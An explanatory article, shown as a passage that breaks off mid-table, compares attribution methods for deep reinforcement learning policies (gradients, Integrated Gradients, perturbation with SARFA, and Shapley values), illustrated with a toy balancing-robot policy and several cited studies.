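# Comparing attribution methods for deep reinforcement learning policies: Integrated Gradients, perturbation and learned masks

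## What an attribution for a control policy explains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers such as joint angles, velocities or pixel brightnesses, and responds with an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores what has just happened. Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards from some moment t onwards:

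G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions. The value function gives the agent's expected return from a given state if it follows its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks approximate one or both of these functions. Many systems contain two networks that receive the same observation. One produces actions, and the other produces a value estimate, which may be wrong.

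An attribution takes one number F(s) that a deep reinforcement learning system produces from an observation s = (s₁, …, sₙ) and gives each feature sᵢ a score φᵢ for its share in that number. A positive score means that the feature pushed F up and a negative score means that it pushed F down, though some methods give only magnitudes. F is called the target. Without a specified target, the question "how much did this joint angle count?" has no definite answer. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) criticise earlier work for often leaving the target ambiguous or conflating several targets.

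### The Gaussian policy and a balancing robot

In continuous control, the action is a vector of real numbers, such as the torques of several motors. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reported that the vast majority of continuous control applications used a Gaussian (normal) distribution over actions, and *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) described a variant of it as the most common choice.

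The policy network takes the observation as input and outputs a mean μⱼ for each action dimension j. The standard deviation σⱼ is either another output of the network or a separate parameter learned for each dimension. The policy then draws uⱼ from the Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation, independently for each dimension. A Gaussian sample can be any real number, but most environments accept actions only within a bounded range, often −1 to 1. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used training algorithm, handled this by setting the action to aⱼ = tanh(uⱼ), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1.

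The basic Gaussian policy in the code for the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two hidden layers of 256 units and a final layer that outputs the means. With 17 inputs and six motors, it has about 72,000 parameters. Attributions are of interest because none of these parameters has a meaning that an engineer could look up.

A much smaller policy is enough to show the difficulties. Take a balancing robot with one motor and three inputs: its tilt, a second tilt sensor that always agrees with the first, and its tilt rate, which is the speed at which the tilt is changing. With the noise switched off, its policy is

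a = tanh(tilt + second tilt + rate).

At the observation (1, 1, 0.5) the sum is 2.5 and the action is tanh(2.5) = 0.987, nearly full power.

Even in this example, the attribution could have several targets. If the target is the sum before the tanh, the inputs' shares are 1, 1 and 0.5. If it is the motor command, 0.987, the right split is not obvious because the tanh is nonlinear. With the noise switched on, the target could also be the average command, which is about 0.936 for σ = 1 because the tanh flattens upward noise but lets much of the downward noise through.

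### Targets within the action

Choosing what to attribute is easier in Atari video games, a standard test bed for deep reinforcement learning from images. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) sets up the game MsPacman with a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input and a policy that picks from nine discrete actions. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability. One can attribute the probability of "left", or the gap between "left" and "right", to explain why the agent did one thing rather than another.

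A motor torque is continuous rather than chosen from a list of actions. Beechey and colleagues point out that any particular action in a continuous space generally has probability zero, which leaves nothing to divide among the features. The probability density is not zero, but it is an awkward target for attribution. Suppose the policy draws exactly its mean and the standard deviation σ is fixed. The density peaks at the mean, so a very small change in any feature shifts the mean slightly but barely changes the density of that action. Every feature then looks irrelevant, including the ones that determined the mean.

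For this reason Beechey and colleagues take the Gaussian mean itself as the target, asking, for example, how a pendulum's angular velocity influences the expected torque. They assume a fixed σ. If the network also outputs σ, a feature can make the action more variable without changing its mean, and an attribution of the mean will not show this. They give no worked example for continuous actions because it would require estimating how often the policy visits each part of a continuous state space. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) greatly reduces the computation by training networks to predict the scores, but it does so for discrete actions and names continuous state spaces as an open challenge.

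A policy with several outputs also needs a rule for combining scores. Seventeen inputs and six motors give 102 scores for a single moment, and reducing these to one score per input means combining six scores for each input. The result depends on how they are combined. Suppose a feature raises one torque by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3. The signed scores sum to zero, while their magnitudes sum to 0.6. Summing magnitudes loses the direction of each change and gives 0.3 at a strong hip motor the same weight as 0.3 at a weak ankle motor. "The whole action" can therefore refer to several different targets, so a study that uses it has to give its formula.

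### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A person may want more than the agent's action explained. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three targets of explanation. Behaviour is how the agent acts. Outcomes are the measurable consequences of its actions, which they measure by the expected return. Predictions are estimates of those outcomes, such as the output of a value network.

Explanations of outcomes and of predictions both concern the return, but they differ in what the feature is hidden from. To explain an outcome, Beechey and colleagues hide a feature from the policy in the state being explained, let the agent act on the remaining features, and compute the return it then collects. To explain a prediction, they hide the feature only from the estimator, while the agent still acts with full information. In both cases they score the features with Shapley values, which average a feature's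 contribution over all orders of revealing the features.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an example in which a feature matters for the value estimate but not for the action. An agent moves on a small grid and knows its x and y coordinates. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 10. The best move is North from every square. The return is 8 from the two squares with y = 1 and 9 from the two squares with y = 2. Somebody who knows neither coordinate predicts the average, 8.5. Learning that y = 1 lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the person already knows x, so the y coordinate scores −0.5 for the value estimate. It scores zero for both the action and the return, because the agent still goes North and gets a return of 8 when y is hidden.

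The 2025 paper works through a driving example in which the same feature gets three different scores. A car follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the distance is 10 miles, but both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. At the second junction the arrow points left, the distance is 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Rewards are as on the grid. The arrow's scores are these:

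| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At both junctions the sign raises the probability of the chosen turn from 0.5 to 1, and the arrow and the distance each account for half of that increase. At the first junction this has no effect on the return, which is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second, a car without the sign would turn at random, for a return of either 9 or −1 and an average of 4. The sign raises the average to 9, and the arrow accounts for half of the 5-point gain. The prediction scores only reflect that the car is further from its destination at the first junction than at the second.

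A feature can also affect the return without affecting the value estimate. An optimal Tic-Tac-Toe player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value estimate is zero in every position, and all nine squares get attribution scores of zero for it. But when the opponent has two marks in a row and threatens to win, those two marks get the highest scores for the return, because an agent that cannot see them may fail to block.

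Several applied studies had run SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, on value functions to explain their agents. In 2023 Beechey and colleagues argued that the resulting scores had no meaningful relation to how the agent behaves or performs. In a 2025 paper they gave such scores a legitimate but narrower use, as explanations of the value estimate. They also warned that attributions for any of the three targets do not reveal causal mechanisms, and that any mechanism a reader infers from the scores is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

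### Linked sensors

In the driving example, the method of Beechey and colleagues gives the distance as much credit for the turn as the arrow, although the car steers by the arrow alone. This is because the method gives credit for information, and either reading is enough to identify the turn in the two states that the car visits.

Robots have many such links because their sensors measure one body that obeys the laws of physics. The balancing robot is an extreme case, since its two tilt readings always agree and an observation such as (1, 0, 0.5) never occurs. Its policy therefore gives the same action as another policy, a = tanh(2 × tilt + rate), at every observation the robot can have, even though the other policy ignores the second tilt sensor. There is no reason to treat the two policies differently when explaining the robot's behaviour, but there is when explaining the network, because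 only one of the networks uses the second sensor.

Researchers disagree about which of these an attribution should capture. Beechey and colleagues object to feeding a policy impossible observations, arguing that its response to an undefined state has no interpretation. They also report the opposing argument, that methods which do this guarantee a score of zero to any input the network does not use. They reply that trained networks tend to use every input to some degree, so the guarantee seldom applies.

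### Which feature and which moment

Features are also physically linked across time steps. When the balancing robot sends 0.987 to its motor, the wheels move under the body, which affects the next tilt reading. Atari games have the same feedback loop, but slightly changing a few pixels often doesn't change the chosen action, so the next frame stays the same. With a continuous policy, almost any change in a feature slightly changes the torque, which alters the next observation. Over the following steps, the policy may correct or amplify the disturbance.

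A feature's effect on the action at one moment therefore does not determine its effect on the return. Attributing the robot's action requires only its formula, but attributing its return would also require the reward and the physics of the wheels.

When the return is the target, an explanation also has to cover which time steps matter. A robot standing upright on a flat floor may lose nothing from a poor torque that could topple it just after a shove. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) therefore separates feature-level methods, which look for the important inputs, from state-level methods, which look for the critical steps of an episode. StateMask, a state-level method from 2023, learns at which steps the agent could act at random with little loss of return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) similarly groups more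 than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the policy as a whole. The tilt sensor can have a high score at step 40 even if that step has no importance for the return, and a critical step need not have one dominant sensor.

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied both questions in a single robot policy. The policy controls a simulated arm using four kinds of input: an outside camera, a camera on the wrist, the arm's own position readings and a written instruction. For each of 30 tasks, they divided one successful run into three to six phases. They then replaced chosen inputs during chosen phases, let the arm continue from wherever that left it, and recorded whether it still completed the task. For the main results, they replaced the inputs with average values. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases.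 In one group of tasks, for instance, the wrist camera was relatively important early on, and the outside camera became more important towards the end.

They compared the resulting ranking with one based on the immediate change in the action. For each ranking, they replaced the top-ranked inputs, ran the task again and measured the loss of success. Their ranking scored 0.810, the action-based ranking 0.670 and a random one 0.278, where a higher score means a greater loss. The test favours their ranking because it measures task success, which their ranking targeted and the action-based one did not. The results are good evidence that the two targets lead to different rankings, though only for one policy in simulation.

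The same experiments show that a policy can reach the same outcome through different actions. Kim and Park took pairs of inputs from different phases that appeared to carry overlapping information, and removed the earlier one. In 62.5 per cent of these cases, averaged over tasks, the later input helped the arm complete the task without returning it to its original path.

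## Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution uses derivatives that a neural network's training software can already compute. The partial derivative ∂F/∂sᵢ is the rate at which the target F changes when feature sᵢ moves slightly and the other features stay fixed. These derivatives form the gradient of F. A policy with several action dimensions has one gradient for each, and these are the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. Each row takes one backward pass through the network, so the method needs little computation even for an image with thousands of pixels.

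*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) first applied gradient saliency to game-playing agents, using a network trained on the Atari driving game Enduro. One part of the network estimated the value of the current state, and another estimated the advantage of each action, or how much better it was than the average action. Wang and colleagues computed the gradient of each part with respect to the pixels and laid it over the screen as a saliency map, in which strong colour marks large gradients. The value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map showed little on an open road but highlighted a car immediately in front.

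*Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) applied the same technique to a shooting game and took large gradients around the monster as a sign of reasonable learning. Such interpretations became common. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found 11 papers that used various kinds of saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour.

### Saturation

The balancing robot shows how a gradient can mislead. At the observation (1, 1, 0.5), its inputs add up to 2.5, so its action is tanh(2.5) = 0.987. The tanh curve is almost flat there, with a slope of 1 − tanh²(2.5) = 0.027. Every input has a weight of 1 in the sum, so all three gradients are 0.027. If we read these gradients as attributions, the observation seems to have had little effect on the action, even though the action is close to the motor's limit. The tilt rate also gets the same attribution as each tilt reading, although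 its value is half as large.

This flattening is called saturation, and it also distorts comparisons over time. When the robot is almost upright, at (0.1, 0.1, 0.05), its action is only 0.245 but each gradient is 0.940. A plot of the gradients over an episode would make the sensors appear least important when the robot leans furthest and its motor works hardest.

The gradient still correctly measures the effect of small disturbances. If one tilt sensor drifts by 0.1 at the original observation, the motor command changes by less than 0.003. But the gradient doesn't explain why the command was nearly 1. Using the sum before the tanh as the target would avoid the problem here, since its gradients are all 1, but in a deep network hidden units can saturate too.

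### Adding up the gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Their method, Integrated Gradients (IG), starts from a baseline s′ and adds up the gradients on the way to the actual observation s, so it includes the stretch where the function was still rising:

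IGᵢ(s) = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂sᵢ (s′ + α(s − s′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all features move in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. The integral is the average gradient with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in that feature.

With a baseline of zero, the integration path is (α, α, 0.5α), and the inputs along it add up to 2.5α. The slope of the tanh starts at 1 and falls to 0.027, with an average of tanh(2.5)/2.5 = 0.395. Multiplying this average by the distances 1, 1 and 0.5 gives attributions of 0.395, 0.395 and 0.197, which add up to the motor command of 0.987.

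The sum comes out right because of a general property, completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(s) = F(s) − F(s′)

By the chain rule, F changes along the path at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient times its change from baseline to input. Integrating that rate gives the total change in F. The scores sum to this total, a property called completeness, so they are in the units of the target. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to the scores' size and sign.

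Software replaces the integral with the average gradient at m points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, and advised checking the sum of the scores against F(s) − F(s′). For the robot, their formula with ten points gives a sum of 0.865, about 12 per cent too low, because it takes the gradient at the end of each interval, where the tanh is flatter. With 100 points the sum is 0.974. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval gives 0.987 with ten points.

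IG depends only on the function the network computes, not on how its layers are arranged. The robot policy that ignores the second tilt sensor, a = tanh(2 × tilt + rate), computes a different function from the original and gets IG scores of 0.789, 0 and 0.197. In the dispute over linked sensors, IG therefore explains the network rather than the behaviour.

### What counts as the baseline

IG explains the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so the scores depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys "a complete absence of signal" and produces an output near zero. For image recognition, they suggest a black image.

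Robot sensors rarely have such a value. For the balancing robot, a tilt of zero means that it is upright, which is useful information. For a walking robot, setting every input to zero might describe a pose with all its joints straight and its body at floor level. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average input, samples from the training data and a reference suited to the type of input. For a robot, the last could be its resting posture.

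Suppose the balancing robot spends most of its time driving uphill, so that its average observation is (0.8, 0.8, 0). This baseline changes the ranking:

| Baseline | Action there | Tilt | Second tilt | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.197 | 0.987 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0) | 0.922 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| (−1, −1, 2) | 0 | 0.789 | 0.789 | −0.592 | 0.987 |

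(The scores are rounded, so they may not add up exactly to the totals.)

With the upright posture as the baseline, each tilt reading counts twice as much as the rate. With the average observation as the baseline, the rate counts more than both tilt readings together, because the tilt is close to its average. Both rankings are correct. The one from the upright baseline explains why the motor is running at nearly full power rather than not at all, and the one from the average explains why it is running slightly harder than usual.

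The last row shows why a baseline needs more than a near-zero output. At (−1, −1, 2) the robot leans the other way while swinging back fast. The two effects cancel, so the motor command is zero even though the observation is informative. With this baseline, the rate seems to work against the action only because it was higher at the baseline.

Averaging the scores over several baselines avoids depending on a single posture. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the averaged scores add up to F(s) minus the average output at the baselines. This average output generally differs from the output at the average baseline. With the first two baselines in the table, the averaged scores add up to 0.526. With a single baseline halfway between them, (0.4, 0.4, 0), the scores add up to only 0.323.

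There is little evidence on which baseline works best for robot policies. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied IG to agents that controlled simulated robot arms from camera images. Using the average image as the baseline gave better maps than using a black one, but covering up parts of the image gave the most interpretable maps overall. These comparisons were based on how the maps looked, which doesn't establish what the policies relied on.

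### Normalised inputs

Many training programs subtract each observation feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. A zero at the network's input then means the average observation, while a zero from the sensor may mean an upright posture. Two engineers who both report "a zero baseline" may therefore have used different baselines, one from the first row of the table and the other from the second.

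Rescaling does not otherwise affect IG. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the scores stay the same if the input and baseline are shifted and stretched together and the model is adjusted to match. The plain gradient lacks this property. If an engineer records the tilt rate in degrees per second instead of radians per second, the gradient for that input becomes about 57 times smaller, although the robot behaves exactly as before. Ranking joint angles against velocities by their raw gradients therefore depends partly on the choice of units.

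### The path between baseline and observation

Other paths from the baseline to the observation also satisfy completeness. Suppose the balancing robot's inputs change one at a time, starting from zero. Raising the first tilt reading to 1 takes the action to 0.762. Raising the second adds 0.202, and the rate adds the last 0.023. These scores also sum to 0.987, but the first tilt sensor now gets almost four times as much credit as the second, which is identical. Checking completeness can therefore catch arithmetic errors but can't confirm that the credit is split correctly.

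Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Shapley values also give these features equal scores, but they average over many paths.

The straight line IG follows from the baseline to the input can pass through impossible observations. For example, software often represents a pendulum's angle by its cosine and sine. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is not the cosine and sine of any angle. IG uses the policy's gradient there, although training never required the policy to behave sensibly at that point.

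Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the agent's own trajectory is a more natural integration path for reinforcement learning. They trained teams in the strategy game StarCraft II and divided the team's estimated return among its members. Their path followed the recorded observations and actions from the current step to the end of the episode, where the estimated return is zero. Straight lines joined neighbouring steps, so the path stayed close to situations that had occurred.

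The teams played well, which shows that the scores were a useful training signal but not that they were faithful explanations. The method also suits value estimates better than actions, because a value estimate concerns the rest of the episode, while a motor command depends only on the current observation. If the same observation led to two different endings, the scores for the command would differ even though the policy had computed the command identically.

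### Several motors

Suppose the balancing robot has a second motor with the command tanh(tilt + second tilt − rate). When both tilts are 1 and the rate is 0.5, this command is 0.905, and the scores from a zero baseline are 0.603 for each tilt and −0.302 for the rate. The rate raises the first motor's command by 0.197 and lowers the second's by 0.302.

Adding the signed scores gives −0.104 for the rate and 0.998 for each tilt reading. These equal the IG scores for the sum of the two commands, because IG is linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of their scores. An engineer can therefore give a strong hip motor more weight than a weak ankle motor and keep completeness. But the engineer may not care about the sum. If the motors turn opposite wheels, for instance, the difference between the commands determines how the robot steers.

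Adding magnitudes instead gives the rate a score of 0.499, but the total no longer matches any change in the action. A third option is to choose a single quantity before running IG, such as the sum of the squared commands as a measure of effort. The scores then add up to the change in effort from the baseline, but they no longer show which way each motor was pushed.

### Two studies of game-playing agents

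Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared six kinds of gradient map, but not IG, on agents playing the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They found the plain gradient too noisy to be much use for debugging. They preferred guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network. This method gave the most stable maps and picked out most of the objects in the games.

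The maps helped the researchers find two programming errors in an agent that still scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest. The clue was that its gradients looked orderly in the advantage part of the network but chaotic in the value part. The researchers also suspected that another agent had learned to stay at one depth and shoot whatever appeared there, because fish at other depths had hardly any gradient.

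Rosynski and colleagues had less success explaining individual actions. They expected Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map for a chosen output, to highlight the fish that the submarine was fleeing or chasing, but the map had no visible connection to the action taken. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, can give a score of zero to a feature that changed the output. Earlier work on image classifiers had also found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image regardless of what the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues argued that this did not apply to their agents, but they based this on how the maps looked.

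A separate study used IG to explain a CoinRun agent's estimate of its chance of success. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers scored the activations of a hidden layer rather than pixels, using zero activation as the baseline and ten points on the path. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few patterns, several of which responded to recognisable objects such as coins, saws and enemies.

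This let them trace errors in the estimate. In one frame it rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. In another it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a saw.

The researchers also tested whether the patterns affected the agent's behaviour. They edited the network to remove the saw pattern and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other failures barely changed. Making the saws invisible to the original agent raised the figure to 32.20 per cent, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them. This is stronger evidence than a plausible attribution map because it shows the agent relied on the pattern while playing. It supports the pattern as a whole, but not the exact IG score in any one frame.

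Some of those scores had unexpected signs. A saw could score positive in one place and negative right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that credit was split arbitrarily among correlated features. If a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level, the network can add 1 percentage point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its estimate will be the same. A robot's linked sensors could produce the same effect.

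IG works on named numerical inputs as well as images. *Towards understanding of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents used in Cloud Resource Management* (Małota, Koperek and Funika, 2023) applies it to agents that add or remove virtual machines in a simulated data centre. One agent removed a large machine although processors were busy and jobs were waiting, and IG attributed the decision mainly to the two measures of processor use. These inputs resemble a robot's sensor readings, but the agent chose from a short list of actions. Researchers have also applied IG to a four-legged robot, whose actions were continuous.

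### Newer paths

Much recent work on IG tries to reduce noise by changing the path. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the noise in image maps comes from the straight-line path, which introduces fine texture at the same rate as the main shapes. Their method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into components, then introduces the largest components first. Completeness still holds, and computing time increases by about 16 per cent.

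They tested the method on image classifiers by adding and removing pixels in order of attribution score and recording the network's confidence. On ImageNet photographs with one common network, the new path scored 0.342 and ordinary IG scored 0.159 (higher is better). An older variant that gradually sharpens a blurred image scored 0.312 there, and it beat the new method on pet photographs with the same network. The researchers note that their mathematical argument for the path does not guarantee faithful attributions.

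The paper does not test the method on reinforcement learning policies. A small trial on text showed no clear benefit from ordering the components. The method would change nothing for a robot that receives a single list of sensor readings, because a list is a matrix with one row and has only one component. The path is then the same straight line as in standard Integrated Gradients. The method also starts from a black image, so the problem of choosing a baseline remains.

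Some variants use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data, to keep the path close to observations that could really occur. These may be more relevant for robots, and they directly address the pendulum's impossible angles. However, the user has to train a second network, and its errors can affect the scores.

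## Removing inputs and Shapley values

Another way to find out how much a feature counts is to take it away. Perturbation-based attribution replaces one feature of the observation, runs the policy again and measures the change in the target:

φᵢ(s) = F(s) − F(s with feature i replaced)

Removing features one at a time takes one extra run per feature and no gradients, so it works even when a researcher can only feed a policy inputs and read its outputs. But a network needs a number at every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The removal operator is the rule for choosing this replacement value.

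### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied the idea to agents that play from images. The simplest way to remove part of an image is to cover it with a grey square, but the square adds edges and a colour of its own, which may affect the network's output. They therefore blurred a small region around each pixel position (i, j):

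Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here Iₜ is the current frame and A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of it. M(i, j) is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that are highest at (i, j) and fade with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. If the ball in a game of Pong is at that position, the blur smears it and gives the policy less precise information about where the ball is.

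The score of the position is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

where π_u is the list of numbers that the network computes for the actions just before turning them into probabilities. I₁:ₜ stands for all frames up to now, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred. A second map uses the squared change in the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues computed the scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, which means 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

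One of Greydanus and colleagues' agents beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency map highlighted the agent's paddle and little else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and was playing a precise sequence of moves. But the agent had a memory, and the blur altered only the latest frame, so the ball may have got a low score because the agent could work out its position from earlier frames.

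The score is easy to adapt to robots by replacing π_u with the average torques. The blur does not carry over to a list of sensor readings, because a joint angle has no neighbouring pixels to blend into.

### Effects on the chosen action

The squared distance adds up changes across all actions, so a feature can score highly even if it has little to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two black pieces. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move, so earlier methods marked it as important.

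Their correction, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), uses Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Specificity is measured by the drop in the chosen action â's share when a feature is removed: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If the removal lowers every Q-value equally, as with the queen, Δp is zero.

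The share of â can also fall because the removal makes some other move more attractive. To reduce the score in such cases, SARFA computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves before and after the removal. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score combines both parts in a harmonic mean:

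K = 1 / (1 + D),  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 0 and 0, and the agent picks the first. A removal that lowers all three by the same amount scores 0. One that lowers only the first to 0 scores 0.62. One that raises only the second to 2 scores 0.45. It would score 0.48 without the penalty for affecting other actions (K = 1), so the penalty is quite mild in this example.

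Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with maps and some without. The players solved 72 per cent of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57 per cent with no map and 41 per cent with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. With maps from a third method, which uses the plain drop in the chosen action's Q-value, they solved only 25 per cent. The paper's text describes this third method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its reported percentages. SARFA also agreed best with three experts who had marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. These results show that SARFA picks out pieces that matter for the solution. They are weaker evidence about what Stockfish relies on, since a program could find the right move in a way that no expert would recognise.

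SARFA has no direct counterpart in continuous control, because it needs a Q-value for every available action, and a Gaussian policy outputs a mean torque without a list of alternatives. Some training algorithms also produce a second network that estimates the Q-value of any torque, so a researcher could sample a few torques for comparison. The scores would then depend on the sample, because a torque of 0.98 is nearly as good as one of 0.99, and each near-copy in the sample reduces the chosen torque's share. A researcher could also compare motors, for example by testing whether a sensor affects the hip more than the ankle, but both torques are parts of the same action, not alternatives to each other.

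### Removing one tilt sensor or both

For the balancing robot, the obvious replacement value is zero. At the observation (1, 1, 0.5), where the command is 0.987, setting the first tilt reading to zero gives tanh(1.5) = 0.905, so the sensor scores 0.081. The second tilt sensor scores the same, and the tilt rate scores 0.023. All three scores are small because the tanh is saturated at this observation.

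Setting both tilt readings to zero gives tanh(0.5) = 0.462, a drop of 0.524, which is more than three times the sum of the two separate drops. Someone who tests one sensor at a time would conclude that tilt hardly matters, because the remaining tilt reading keeps the motor near its limit.

Setting only one tilt reading to zero also creates an impossible observation. If we instead fill in the missing reading from its twin, the policy receives (1, 1, 0.5) again, so removing the sensor does not change the policy's output.

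These two replacements are simple cases of two general removal operators. Marginal removal keeps the known features and draws the missing ones from other recorded observations, regardless of whether the combination makes sense. Conditional removal draws the missing features only from observations that match the known ones. If C is the set of known features, the value v(C) of the target with only those features known is

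marginal: v(C) = E[F(s_C, S_rest)]
conditional: v(C) = E[F(S) | S_C = s_C]

where E is an average over the observations S that the robot encounters, and S_rest contains their values for the missing features.

Suppose the robot's tilt is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and its rate is independently 0.5 or −0.5, also with equal probability. Marginal removal of the first tilt sensor gives the policy (1, 1, 0.5) half the time and the impossible input (−1, 1, 0.5) the other half. The average command is 0.724, so the sensor scores 0.262. With conditional removal, the second sensor's reading determines the missing value, so the score is zero.

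With either operator, removing features one at a time fails to account for features that can substitute for each other. Conditional removal makes this worse, since each tilt sensor now scores exactly zero even though the robot depends on tilt information.

### Averaging over all orders

Shapley values deal with backups by testing a feature alongside every combination of the others. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. With n features, the score is

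φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all sets C that leave out feature i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in C are known.

The robot has three features and therefore six orders. Starting from an observation of all zeros and revealing the actual readings one by one gives these gains:

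| Order of revealing | Tilt | Second tilt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, second tilt, rate | 0.762 | 0.202 | 0.023 |
| Second tilt, tilt, rate | 0.202 | 0.762 | 0.023 |
| Tilt, rate, second tilt | 0.762 | 0.081 | 0.144 |
| Second tilt, rate, tilt | 0.081 | 0.762 | 0.144 |
| Rate, tilt, second tilt | 0.443 | 0.081 | 0.462 |
| Rate, second tilt, tilt | 0.081 | 0.443 | 0.462 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.389** | **0.389** | **0.209** |

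(The averages use unrounded gains.)

The gains in each row add up to the full command of 0.987, so the Shapley values do too. Removing one feature at a time gives scores of 0.081, 0.081 and 0.023, which the table shows as each feature's gain when it comes last.

IG with the same baseline gave 0.395, 0.395 and 0.197, which are close to the Shapley values. The rate gets slightly more credit under Shapley values because it is added first in two of the six orders, where it gets all the credit for the steep early part of the tanh curve. IG raises all three readings together, so the rate shares the credit for that part with the larger tilt readings. If the target is the sum before the tanh, both methods give 1, 1 and 0.5, since each feature then adds the same amount in every order.

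The choice of removal operator can make a larger difference. The next table compares the original policy with the one that ignores the second tilt sensor, using the same distribution of tilts and rates as the previous example. The scores are listed in the order tilt, second tilt, rate.

| Method | tanh(tilt + second tilt + rate) | tanh(2 × tilt + rate) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 0.395, 0.395, 0.197 | 0.789, 0, 0.197 |
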